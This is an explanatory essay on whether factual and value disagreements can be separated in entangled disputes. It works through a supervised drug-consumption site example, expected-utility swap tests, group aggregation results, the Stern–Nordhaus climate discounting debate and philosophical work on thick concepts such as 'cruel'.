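# Can language models separate factual from value disagreement in entangled disputes?

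## What does it mean to disagree about facts or about values?

Public disputes usually involve disagreement about both facts and values. People disagree about facts such as whether a policy works, what it costs, and what would happen without it. They also disagree about what matters, and how much. The distinction is useful because evidence bears more directly on factual disagreement than on value disagreement. But the two often appear in the same sentences and rely on the same evidence. A dispute is *entangled* when they mix in this way, so that a listener cannot identify either one directly from what the parties say. Researchers have begun to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can separate the two.

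Frances and Oscar, two residents of a city, disagree about whether it should open a supervised drug-consumption site, where trained staff watch for overdoses while people take drugs they obtained elsewhere. Frances supports the site and expects it to prevent many deaths, while Oscar opposes it and expects it to prevent few. Oscar also expects disorder in the surrounding streets, such as discarded needles, dealing and people asleep in doorways, but Frances thinks little of this would be new. Even if they agreed on all these predictions, they would weigh them differently. Frances thinks saving a life outweighs a great deal of trouble on the street, while Oscar thinks the city is too quick to forget what it owes the people who live there. Finally, Oscar says the site "enables" drug use, and Frances denies this.

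### Factual claims and value claims

A *factual claim* is a claim about what is, was or will be the case. A *value claim* is a claim about what is good, bad, right, wrong or more important. A factual claim need not be true or settled. "The site will prevent no deaths" is a factual claim even if it is false or nobody ever finds out whether it is true.

Forecasts and causal claims are factual claims too, although people often treat them as matters of opinion. An estimate of how many deaths the site would prevent is both a forecast and a causal claim, because it compares the city with the site to the same city without it. Only one of those cities will ever exist, so the number is hard to know, but it is still a question of fact rather than value.

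Claims about what other people value are also factual claims. In *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) describes two men who disagree about whether most voters will favour a proposed tax. The men may have the same attitude to the tax themselves, but they hold different beliefs about voters' attitudes. Similarly, a survey could check the factual claim that "most people near the site don't want it", but not the value claim that "the city should defer to the people near the site". People can move from one kind of claim to the other within a sentence.

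At first, the disagreement over deaths looks factual, and the disagreement over how to weigh a death against a neighbourhood's peace looks evaluative. The disagreement over disorder looks mostly factual because someone could count needles and calls to the police, though Frances and Oscar might still differ over whether a man asleep in a doorway is disorder at all. "Enables" looks both factual and evaluative. It describes an effect of the site and blames the site for it, so it at least resembles words such as "cruel", which philosophers call thick because they describe and evaluate together.

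### From "is" to "ought"

The best-known reason for separating factual claims from value claims comes from a paragraph in Hume's eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume complained that writers on morals reason for a while in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then without notice start using "ought" in every sentence. He argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how it could follow from premises of an entirely different kind.

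Philosophers usually take the lesson to be that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises. Hume himself is a little more guarded, saying that such a deduction "seems altogether inconceivable" and asking for an explanation. Some have argued, as a counterexample, that from the fact that Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. One can reply that promising is a practice with an obligation built into it, so whoever calls something a promise has already assumed an "ought". A policy question such as the site has no comparable obligation built into its facts.

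Suppose Frances argues that the city should open the site because it would prevent deaths. Oscar could agree that it would prevent deaths but deny that the city should open it, without contradicting himself. Frances needs another premise for her conclusion to follow, perhaps that the city ought to do what prevents deaths unless the burden on others is too great. That is a value claim and an *implicit premise*, meaning a premise that an argument needs but its author did not state. If Hume is right, every argument for a policy has a value premise, even if all its stated premises are statistics.

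This doesn't mean that every policy dispute is about values. Oscar may accept Frances's unstated premise in full and disagree with her only because he thinks the policy would prevent few deaths at a high cost. So after finding the value premise, we still have to find out whether anyone disputes it.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Stevenson, an American philosopher of moral language, considered the people in a dispute as well as their claims. Two people *disagree in belief* when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They *disagree in attitude* when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, because one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, and again neither will let the matter rest. For example, two men planning to have dinner together disagree in attitude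 if one wants a restaurant that the other doesn't like.

Most moral arguments involve disagreement about both facts and values. In Stevenson's main case, a union representative says that it is only right for a company's workers to earn more, and the company's representative says that they should get no more than they do. The two have opposed attitudes to the raise, and they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has gone up or what the company could pay and still make a profit. Their attitudes determine which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this true but irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the raise. The union will gladly stop arguing about living costs if the company accepts the raise while still disputing the union's figures, but neither side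 will consider the matter settled if they agree on every figure and still differ over the raise.

By this definition, Frances and Oscar disagree in attitude simply because one is for the site and the other is against it. That alone doesn't show that their values differ, since attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child who learns that a live coal burns, for example, stops wanting to touch it. We also need to know what the disagreement rests on, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates with two medical researchers. Both want to cure a disease, but they disagree about a treatment because one doubts that it works. This disagreement rests on a belief, so a good trial might end it. If they instead agreed about what each of two treatments would do for two different diseases, but had money for only one and still disagreed about which to fund, the disagreement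 would rest on what they care about. A trial that confirmed what both already believed would not resolve it.

Stevenson declined to predict whether people who agreed on all the facts would come to agree about what to do. It is logically possible that two people could share every belief, having made no error and overlooked no evidence, and still differ because of temperament, early training or social position. The essay leaves open how often this happens. On his view, the assumption that science can always settle such arguments is a useful working maxim because it keeps people looking for discrepancies in their beliefs, but it has no support as a prediction. This seems the right attitude to take to Frances and Oscar as well, since nobody can say in advance whether their quarrel would continue if they agreed on the facts.

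Stevenson also held a more contentious theory, rejected by many philosophers, that moral words serve largely to express and change attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a rival view, on which a person who thinks that eating meat is wrong and a person who denies it have incompatible beliefs, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. One can hold this view and still separate factual from value claims. Frances and Oscar would then have conflicting beliefs both about overdoses and about what the city owes to whom, and a count of overdoses would not by itself settle the second conflict. Only those who think that moral claims are a kind of scientific claim, as some naturalists do, have a reason to resist the separation here.

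How strongly people feel they disagree is an imperfect guide to how much they disagree, or about what. Researchers commonly measure disagreement as the distance between two beliefs, so if Alex gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and Sam gives it 0.3, they disagree by 0.4. Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo tested this measure in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs* with 238 adults in the United States. Each participant rated how true three statements about science, religion, politics or morality were, then saw the ratings of twelve characters and said how much they disagreed with each. The distance between the ratings predicted the answers, but including other features of the beliefs, such as how extreme they were, improved the prediction. The same gap can therefore feel wider to one person than to another, and we can't tell from the feeling whether people disagree about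 how many people will die or about what the city should give up to save them.

### Disagreement about words

A *definitional disagreement* is about what a word covers, rather than about facts or values. In the standard example, from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. Once they notice the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

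Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about the meaning of some expression in that sentence. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on what the parties disagree about, not just on the sentence. Two people who agree on how the man and the squirrel moved may have only a verbal dispute over "the man went round the squirrel". If they disagree about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence is about a fact they could investigate.

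Whether people who argue over "The site enables drug use" disagree about facts or values can depend on what else they believe. Suppose Frances and Oscar agree that the site would make drug use safer without changing how many people use drugs or how often. If Oscar still says "enables" and means only that the staff assist with something people would do anyway, Frances can accept the word without conceding anything. If they disagree about the site's effect on drug use, their disagreement over the word includes a factual dispute about causes. Oscar may also mean that a city should not assist with something harmful even where doing so saves lives, which is a serious value claim. Identifying the kind of disagreement requires asking Oscar what "enables" means here, or at least reading much more of what Oscar says.

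The parties also can't always just drop the word. Chalmers points out that whether an act counts as "torture" or "terrorism" may be a verbal question at one level and still seriously affect how a community regards the act. "Enables" is a milder word, but a council member who publicly concedes that it applies has probably also conceded some of the blame it implies.

### Cruxes

Frances and Oscar could each give many reasons for their conclusions, but most of those reasons might not matter. A *crux* is a question such that a person who changed their answer to it would change their conclusion. *Crux*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term for beliefs, so that a belief is a crux for a view if a person who gave up the belief would also give up the view. The Center for Applied Rationality did much to popularize the term, and it teaches a method called double crux,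 in which two parties search together for a crux they share. A crux may be a factual question or a value question, and one that is a value question is called a *value crux*.

In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the Center's handbook, Sabien imagines someone who supports school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften the differences between rich and poor pupils. If this person sees good evidence that dress codes do neither, they may drop the view, which shows that it depended on those beliefs. Or they may keep it and discover that they had some other reason all along.

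People sometimes offer reasons that are not cruxes because they want to win. Sabien describes a debater who hides the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the opponent wastes time on the others. People can also do this without meaning to. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky recalls people who dismissed his ideas about superintelligence because he had no doctorate. He thinks that they rejected the ideas at once because they seemed strange, then looked for a justification, and that they would have raised a different objection if he had had a doctorate. His evidence is mainly the case of Eric Drexler, who met the same demand over nanotechnology. Drexler spent six years on the technical details and a doctorate and, as far as Yudkowsky ever heard, changed none of the critics' minds. This is an anecdote, told by someone with a stake in thinking the objection insincere,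 but most people will recognise the pattern in themselves as well as in their opponents.

When Oscar mentions disorder, we can ask whether he would support a site that caused none. If he would, disorder is a crux for him, and a factual one so long as he and Frances agree on what counts as disorder. If he would still oppose the site, disorder is a reason he gave but not a crux. He might also have two reasons that are each sufficient, in which case neither is a crux alone, though the pair matters a great deal. The two sides can also have different kinds of crux. Frances might stop supporting the site if she learned that it prevented no deaths, while Oscar's opposition might depend on whether a city may ever assist with drug use. A study of deaths could then change Frances's mind but not Oscar's.

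### Why give the sorting to a language model

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to write a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. The user's text is the *prompt*, and one complete answer is a *rollout*. The program usually picks its words partly at random, so repeated rollouts on one prompt can differ. A model asked twice what Frances and Oscar really disagree about may name deaths the first time and the word "enables" the second, which is a reason not to judge a model by a single answer.

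People want models to separate factual from value disputes because the two call for different remedies. Evidence can narrow a factual dispute, so a council can look at what happened in other cities, or open the site for a trial year and keep records. A value dispute calls for a vote or for negotiation, for instance over the site's location and hours. Stevenson's union and company might accept arbitration if they agreed on every fact and were still at odds, because each would prefer even an unfavourable decision to a continued deadlock. A council that mistakes a value dispute for a factual one will pay for another study that changes nobody's mind, while one that makes the opposite mistake will hold a vote on something that a year of records would have answered.

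A good mediator can separate factual from value disagreements for two people in a room. Few councils could afford to have one do the same for a thousand letters about a drug-consumption site, but a language model can read them cheaply. The model has to do more than label sentences, because the writer may never have stated the value premise, and the meaning of "enables" may depend on what the writer and the other side already agree about. Unless someone asks Oscar a follow-up question, the model has only the reasons he wrote down.

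## Can a dispute be divided into a factual part and a value part in principle?

If someone asks Frances and Oscar those follow-up questions and they answer in numbers, decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers a standard way to separate their beliefs from their values. In the *expected-utility model*, a person choosing among several acts lists the ways the world might turn out, called states. They give each state s a probability p(s), and they give each act a in each state a utility u(a, s), a number for how good the result would be. The expected utility of an act is the sum of p(s) × u(a, s) over all the states, and the person picks the act with the highest sum. The probabilities represent the person's beliefs, the utilities represent their values, and the choice depends on both.

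Frances and Oscar can use a simple version. Let v be the number of disorder incidents that a person would accept to prevent one death. Then

Net benefit = v × deaths prevented − disorder incidents

where the deaths and incidents are the numbers that the person expects in a year. Anyone who gets a positive answer supports the site. Frances sets v at 40 and expects the site to prevent 5 deaths and cause 50 incidents, so she gets 40 × 5 − 50 = +150. Oscar sets v at 20 and expects 1 death prevented and 150 incidents, so he gets 20 × 1 − 150 = −130. These are invented numbers, and few people could supply their own so readily.

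### The swap test

The *swap test* asks what one side would conclude with the other side's factual beliefs and its own values, and the reverse. For Frances and Oscar it gives four results:

| | Frances's values (v = 40) | Oscar's values (v = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Frances's beliefs (5 deaths, 50 incidents) | +150 | +50 |
| Oscar's beliefs (1 death, 150 incidents) | −110 | −130 |

If Oscar and Frances exchanged forecasts but kept their own values, he would support the site and she would oppose it. If they exchanged only values, neither would change their verdict, even though Frances gives a death twice the weight that Oscar does. So the crux of their dispute is their beliefs, not their values.

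We can also swap one belief at a time. Frances would oppose the site if she accepted only Oscar's figure for deaths (40 × 1 − 50 = −10), but would still support it if she accepted only his figure for disorder (40 × 5 − 150 = +50). Oscar would still oppose the site if he accepted only Frances's figure for deaths (−50) or only her figure for disorder (−30). He would support it only if he accepted both.

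The crux of a dispute depends on the decision as well as on the people making it. Suppose the council proposed a different site, and Frances and Oscar agreed that it would prevent 3 deaths and cause 100 incidents. Frances would score it +20 and Oscar −40, so they would now have a pure value dispute, even though their values hadn't changed.

The formula cannot represent an Oscar who thinks that a city may never assist with drug use, however many lives it saves. But the swap test uses only verdicts, so we can still run it. This Oscar would oppose the site even if he accepted Frances's forecasts, and Frances would oppose it if she accepted his. She would therefore change her mind if she adopted either his forecasts or his values, while he would change his only if he adopted both of hers. Calling such a dispute simply factual or simply evaluative would be misleading.

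### What share of the disagreement is factual?

How much of the disagreement is about facts depends on whether we replace beliefs or values first. The gap between Frances's +150 and Oscar's −130 is 280 points. If we start with Frances and replace her beliefs with Oscar's, the result falls by 260, to −110. Replacing her values as well lowers it by another 20, so beliefs account for 93% of the gap. If we replace her values first, the result falls by 100, to +50, and replacing her beliefs then lowers it by 180, so beliefs account for 64%.

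The two answers differ because the formula multiplies a value by a belief. Frances and Oscar differ by 20 points per death, and that difference matters more if the site prevents 5 deaths than if it prevents 1. Of the 280 points, 180 come from beliefs alone and 20 from values alone, regardless of the order in which we change them. The other 80 come from the two differences together (20 points per death × 4 deaths), and are attributed to whichever we change first.

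One remedy is to average over the orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this method in the 1950s to divide what a group of players earn together. Each player receives their average contribution over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are beliefs and values, so beliefs get the average of 260 and 180, or 220 points (79% of the gap). Values get the remaining 60 points (21%).

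Averaging removes the dependence on order by splitting the shared 80 points equally, but nothing about Frances or Oscar requires an equal split. The answer also depends on how finely we divide their beliefs. Suppose Frances expects staff to prevent 5 deaths because she predicts 10 life-threatening overdoses and thinks staff will prevent a death in half of them, while Oscar predicts 5 such overdoses and thinks staff will prevent a death in one fifth. If we treat the number of overdoses and the fraction in which staff prevent a death as separate beliefs and average over all six orders, the points due to values fall from 60 to 55, even though neither person has changed their mind.

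The percentage also depends on the unit. If we count in deaths instead of disorder incidents, by dividing each person's result by their own v, Frances's result becomes +3.75 and Oscar's becomes −6.5, and the averaged share for beliefs falls from 79% to 76%. Each of the four results in the table keeps its sign, so beliefs are still the crux under the swap test. This seems a good reason to ask which changes would reverse a verdict rather than ask for a percentage.

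### Why verdicts alone are not enough

So far we have assumed that Frances and Oscar would say what they expect and how they weigh it. Often we know only what people choose or how they vote. Under the expected-utility model, we can't work back from people's choices to their beliefs and values, however many choices we observe, unless we add something.

To see why, take a person with probabilities p(s) and utilities u(a, s), and pick any positive number c(s) for each state. Now imagine a second person with these probabilities and utilities:

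q(s) = p(s) × c(s) / K

w(a, s) = u(a, s) / c(s)

Here K is the sum of p(s) × c(s) over all the states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. When we multiply q(s) by w(a, s), the c(s) cancels and leaves p(s) × u(a, s) / K. The second person's expected utility for any act is therefore the first person's divided by K. Since K is the same positive number for every act, the two people rank all acts in the same order and would always make the same choices, even though their beliefs and values differ.

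For example, suppose Frances thinks there is an even chance that the site works. If it works, it prevents 10 deaths and causes 50 incidents, which she values at +350. If it fails, it only causes the 50 incidents, which she values at −50. Her expected utility is again +150. A second supporter, Nadia, gives the site only a 20% chance of working, but everything that happens if it works matters four times as much to her, so she values success at +1,400 and failure at −50. Her expected utility is 0.2 × 1,400 − 0.8 × 50 = +240. This corresponds to setting c at one quarter if the site works and at one if it fails. Frances and Nadia would vote alike on this site and on any variant of it, so no one could tell from their votes that Nadia is more doubtful than Frances but cares more about what happens if the site works.

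People often care more about the same thing in one state than in another, so Nadia's case is less contrived than it may seem. A farmer might be indifferent between a promise of £100 if the harvest is good and a promise of £100 if it fails. This could mean that the farmer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, or that the farmer puts the chance of failure at 20% and expects money to be worth four times as much in a bad year.

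Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that utility is *state-independent*, meaning that a given outcome is equally good whichever state of the world occurs. In the 1950s the American statistician Leonard Savage set out consistency conditions under which a person's choices appear to reveal a single set of probabilities. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this set is unique only if utility is state-independent, which Savage's conditions do not imply. Without that assumption, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences, so choices of this kind cannot test whether Savage's probabilities are the person's actual beliefs.

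The assumption is reasonable for some disputes. For example, preventing a death is presumably just as good whether or not the site also causes disorder in the city. When it is doubtful, we can ask people for their probabilities directly. If Nadia says 20% and we believe her, her choices then determine her utilities up to the choice of scale.

Conditional questions also help. Nadia's answer to "If you knew that the site would prevent 5 deaths, how much disorder would you accept?" does not depend on her forecast, so it reveals v. It does not reveal whether she cares more about everything in one state than in another, because multiplying all her utilities in that state by four would leave her answer the same. For that she has to compare across states, for instance by saying how good a success would be relative to how bad a failure would be. So the information that separates beliefs from values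 exists, but it comes from what people say about themselves rather than from which side they are on.

### Combining a group's beliefs and values

A council might try to separate facts from values by pooling its members' forecasts into one forecast and their values into one set of values, then calculating what to do. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (1979) that no such procedure can meet all of a short list of modest conditions.

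They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and the group's values only on the members' values. The group also had to adopt any belief that all members shared. Finally, the whole procedure had to be Pareto optimal, meaning that the group never chooses one option when every member prefers another. The only way to pool beliefs that meets all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group adopts one particular member's beliefs whatever the others think.

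An example shows how the conditions conflict. Two councillors both expect the site to cause 50 incidents. The first sets v at 40 and expects the site to prevent 1 death, which gives 40 × 1 − 50 = −10. The second sets v at 8 and expects it to prevent 5 deaths, which gives 8 × 5 − 50 = −10. Both therefore oppose the site. But if the council averages their values (24) and their forecasts (3 deaths prevented), it gets 24 × 3 − 50 = +22 and opens the site.

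This may be less absurd than it looks. The councillors agree only because they differ on both facts and values. If they talked and settled on 3 deaths, the first would score the site at +70 and support it, while the second would still oppose it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by weakening the Pareto condition, so that the group must follow a unanimous preference only where its members also agree about the relevant probabilities. The group's beliefs can then be a weighted average of the members' beliefs, and its values a weighted average of their values. The drawback is that a council may sometimes overrule all its members because their agreement rests on conflicting forecasts.

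Another defect of averaging beliefs is that the result can depend on whether the council averages before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose one councillor gives the site a 50% chance of working and another gives it 10%, for an average of 30%. A trial then produces a result nine times as likely if the site works as if it doesn't. By the usual rule for learning from evidence, the councillors move to 90% and 50%, which average to 70%. But if the council applied the same rule to its own 30%, it would move to 79%.

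*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) showed that a group can avoid this by combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically. Roughly, the group multiplies its members' probabilities instead of adding them. In the example, the group would start at 25% and move to 75% in either order. Given continuity and a minimal version of the Pareto condition, only rules of this form allow a group both to maximise expected utility and to learn from evidence consistently. A group can therefore pool values and beliefs separately, but only if it gives up the full Pareto condition. Hylland and Zeckhauser's conflict would not arise if all the members accepted the same forecast, which is one practical reason to look for factual cruxes before voting.

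### The climate discount rate

Economists have divided one real dispute in much this way. Most of the benefits of cutting greenhouse gas emissions come decades or centuries after the costs, so a cost–benefit analysis depends on the *social discount rate*, the yearly rate at which future benefits lose weight compared with present ones. A common formula for it, the Ramsey rule, is

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the forecast growth of consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is how much less a benefit counts each year simply because it comes later. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. On the most natural reading, g is a factual matter, and δ and η are value judgements.

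The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, called for strong and early action. It set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, for a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that its case for extreme immediate action depended decisively on combining a near-zero δ with a specific utility function. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and a g of about 2%, for a rate of 5.5%. Preventing £1 million of damage a century from now is worth about £249,000 today at Stern's rate and about £4,700 at Nordhaus's.

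We can run the swap test on a policy that would prevent this damage at a cost of £50,000 today, ignoring any effect of growth on the damage. Stern's values with Nordhaus's growth forecast give a rate of 2.1% and a benefit worth about £125,000, so the policy still passes. Nordhaus's values with Stern's forecast give 4.1% and about £18,000, so it still fails. At this cost, the verdict depends only on whose values we use. At £150,000, though, someone with Stern's values would reject the policy if they accepted Nordhaus's forecast, so growth would be a crux for them.

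The shares are again less stable than the verdicts. The growth forecast accounts for 17% or 34% of the gap between the two rates, depending on the order of the swap. If we measure the gap in pounds of present value instead, the forecast accounts for 51% or 5%.

### Are δ and η facts or choices?

So far we have treated δ and η as value judgements, as Stern did. Nordhaus instead chose them together so that the model's rate would match the returns people earn on capital. On his approach, the main question about r is how much capital earns, which is factual, and nearly the whole dispute looks like one that evidence could settle. How much of the dispute is about values therefore depends on how we classify δ and η, and the two sides disagree about that.

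The main argument for using market returns is opportunity cost. If other investments earn 5.5%, a government that funds a climate project earning 2% could have left future people richer by investing elsewhere. Critics reply that market rates come from people's decisions about their own money. Freeman and Groom (2026), in the independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* commissioned by the British Treasury, note that market outcomes also reflect taxes, institutions and the distribution of wealth, and probably leave out the well-being of people not yet born.

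We think the critics are right that market returns cannot settle the matter alone. It is a fact that people discount the future at some rate, but it is a value claim that a government ought to do the same, and Hume's question about the step from "is" to "ought" applies to it. Even someone who grants that step can't read δ and η off a market return, because, as with Frances and Nadia, different combinations can produce the same result. With growth of 2%, a return of 5.5% fits both a δ of 1.5% with an η of 2 and a δ of 3.5% with an η of 1. The first combination describes people who care a good deal about inequality between generations, and the second describes people who are simply impatient.

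Conversely, δ can contain a forecast. Stern set it at 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive, and otherwise gave all generations equal weight. Someone who raised δ to 0.5% because they thought a catastrophe was more likely would be disagreeing with Stern about a fact. The British Treasury's formula puts catastrophic risk in a separate term, which makes the factual part of such a disagreement easier to see.

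Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed economists who had published on discounting and asked for each input separately. Of the 627 they approached, 185 gave numbers. The respondents disagreed about facts as well as values. Their growth forecasts ran from −2% to 5%, their δ from 0 to 8% and their η from 0 to 5. We calculate from the averages and standard deviations that a typical difference in δ would move the Ramsey rate by about 1.5 percentage points, in η by about 1.4 and in growth by about 1.2.

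The experts agreed much more about the rate itself. More than three-quarters would accept a rate of 2%, although their own recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%. That agreement might be enough for a council that needs only a decision, since people can accept the same rate without agreeing on why.

Drupp and colleagues also asked how much weight a government should give to justice towards future generations and to forecasts of financial returns. Eighty percent of respondents wanted both to count, and the average weight on justice was 62%. Those who relied wholly on forecasts tended to recommend a discount rate about 2 percentage points higher than those who relied wholly on justice, which is half the difference between Stern's and Nordhaus's rates.

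The swap test gives the right answer only if the formula includes what people's verdicts depend on, and the experts' answers show that the Ramsey rule leaves some of this out. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's inputs into the rule, the average result was 3.5%, but the average rate that the experts recommended was 2.3%. Many experts had reasons that the rule omits, such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of natural goods. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) had likewise doubted Stern's very low rate while arguing that economists know much less about the right rate than they assume.

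Freeman and Groom, two of the economists behind that survey, ran another for the Treasury in 2026. Two-thirds of the 89 people who answered the question thought the official inputs needed to change. Yet the median recommendations for δ (0.5%) and η (1) matched the official values. The clearest difference was over growth, which the Treasury assumes will be 2%, while the median forecasts were 1.35% over ten years and 1% over a hundred. Judged by the medians, these respondents' disagreement with the Treasury was mostly factual. But medians can hide differences among respondents, and the nine invited experts who gave numbers had a median δ of only 0.1% and a median η of 1.4.

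In their own recommendations, Freeman and Groom treat δ and η as partly factual and partly ethical. They accept evidence from surveys, experiments and public decisions, give more weight to choices made on behalf of society than to private ones, and then check whether the results have acceptable consequences. They arrive at a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%. This seems a sensible way to choose a number, but a critic who rejects the result will have to work out which of the inputs or judgements behind it they disagree with.

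The symbol η is especially hard to classify. Drupp and colleagues point out that an economist may use it for how people spread their own spending over time, for how much they dislike risk, or for how much a society should mind inequality. The first two describe people's preferences and the third is an ethical judgement. So when two economists both write "η = 2", one may be reporting a finding while the other is taking a moral position.

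## Why do words such as "cruel" resist the division?

An economist who sets η may be reporting a finding or taking a moral position, but someone who calls an act cruel seems to do both at once. Suppose Oscar writes to the council that it is cruel for trained staff to sit and watch people harm themselves day after day. Frances replies that leaving the same people to overdose in an alley is crueller. They agree about what the staff would do, and both think cruelty is bad. It is hard to sort either letter into factual claims and value claims.

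Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, introduced the label *thick* for concepts of this kind in 1985. *Thin* concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate a thing but tell us little about what it is like. Thick concepts, such as cruel, selfish and courageous, also describe it. A bad act is selfish, for example, only if it puts the agent's own interests ahead of other people's. Williams held that the world guides how we apply such a concept, and that the concept also guides action, since an act's cruelty is often a reason not to do it.

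The philosopher Hilary Putnam used "cruel" to argue against a sharp line between facts and values. A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher. A historian who writes that a king's cruelties provoked a rebellion has named a cause, which other historians can check against the records. Yet the word seems to mean the same thing in both sentences. Putnam concluded that it fuses description and evaluation, so we cannot separate the factual part from the value.

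### From a description to a thick word

If a thick word both describes and condemns, a plain description might be enough to establish a condemnation, contrary to Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out Philippa Foot's argument for this, which uses the word "rude". Suppose a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Foot thought it would be inconsistent to accept that description and deny that the remark is rude. But calling it rude means saying it is bad in some way, so we seem to have reached an evaluation from a description alone.

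The usual reply applies the same argument to "lewd", a word that many people reject. If an act is an overt sexual display, the argument goes, then it is lewd, and so it is bad in a way. Yet many people accept that an act is an overt sexual display and deny that it is bad in any way, without contradicting themselves. Foot's defenders can answer that these people merely dislike the word, and that refusing to use a word doesn't stop it from applying, just as a dried plum is still a prune if someone refuses to call it one.

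The philosophical question is still open, but the practical problem seems clear. Oscar might argue that the site gives people a place to take drugs, so it enables drug use, and therefore the city is to blame. Frances will accept the first step and reject the last. Whether she accepts the second depends on how much blame she thinks "enables" implies, and a reader of her letter may not be able to tell how much that is.

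### Can we split the word in two?

R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn held that a thick term joins a description to an attitude, and that we can separate the two. On this *separabilist* view, Oscar's "cruel" might combine a factual claim, that the staff knowingly allow suffering they could prevent, with condemnation, which is not a factual claim.

One reason to think the description and the attitude are separable is that the attitude can change while the description stays the same. "Frugal" is usually praise, but Blackburn points out that it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. Another reason is that we sometimes want to criticise the attitude. Blackburn's example is men who call adult women "cute". In his view, they are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object, we need to say what they are responding to and then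 deny that it deserves admiration, which is hard if the description and the attitude are fused. Defenders of fusion reply that they can still name the general kind of feature involved and deny that it merits admiration in an adult.

John McDowell argues that an outsider who had no idea why we condemn cruelty could not learn to apply the word "cruel" to new cases as we do. If the word were a description plus an attitude, the outsider could do this by learning the description alone. But the description is hard to supply. "Knowingly causes physical pain" would include a dentist, who isn't cruel, and leave out a child who invites all but one of the class to a party, who may well be. We could add an exception for medical treatment and a clause about humiliation, but then we would need another for the strict coach and another for the practical joke. We seem to rely on our sense of what is wrong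 with cruelty to decide which ones to add.

In McDowell's argument, an outsider must be able to imagine the attitude behind a word but does not have to share it. An atheist, for example, can become quite good at predicting what believers will call blasphemous. A language model that applied "cruel" correctly to new cases would therefore not refute McDowell, because it would have learned the word from people who condemn cruelty and might be relying on the same evaluative similarities that they do.

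Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept much of McDowell's point but still separate description from evaluation. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because it involves accepting harm to oneself, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and any act with this property is good for the same reason. This description includes the evaluative word "goods", so an outsider who doesn't know which ends are worth a risk cannot tell which acts are courageous. Elstein and Hurka also allow for words whose meaning only partly specifies the description. A just distribution, on their account, is good because it has certain properties that make any such distribution good, but the meaning of "just" doesn't specify which properties.

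We might similarly say that a cruel act is bad because it inflicts or permits suffering that no sufficient good justifies. This rough definition would need more work to distinguish cruelty from negligence, but it lets Frances and Oscar discuss whether the deaths prevented justify standing by while people inject, without using the word "cruel". That is still a value question, so the analysis hasn't made "cruel" neutral, but it has made the evaluation explicit enough to question.

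On our reading of the debate so far, McDowell's argument counts against any claim that a purely neutral description covers exactly the cases that "cruel" covers. It doesn't show that description and evaluation are inseparable, because a separabilist can accept that the evaluation helps determine which cases the word covers. On the other side, Elstein and Hurka offer their analyses only as sketches, and a philosopher who thinks cruelty is a basic notion will expect each one to face a counterexample.

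### Is the evaluation part of the meaning?

Pekka Väyrynen doubts that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. Someone who rejects traditional sexual morality will not want to say "Isolde is chaste", and will also be reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or ask "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither of these sentences says that she is. If praise were simply part of what a speaker says about Isolde by calling her chaste, we would expect it to disappear when the speaker denies that she is chaste or asks whether she is. Väyrynen concludes that the praise is in the background, where speakers take it for granted because most people who use the word approve of chastity. It becomes the topic only when somebody objects.

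Brent Kyle, who thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning, explains the reluctance differently. People who reject the ideal of chastity think that nobody is chaste, so they won't ask a question that assumes someone might be. They also avoid saying that someone "isn't chaste", because it suggests "unchaste", a criticism they don't want to make. Kyle's account works, but it needs two explanations, while Väyrynen's needs only one.

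If "enables" works like "chaste", then when Frances says that the site does *not* enable drug use, she leaves unchallenged the assumption that enabling it would be blameworthy. The summary "the parties disagree about whether the site enables drug use" also leaves this assumption unchallenged, so it frames the question in Oscar's terms even though it looks even-handed.

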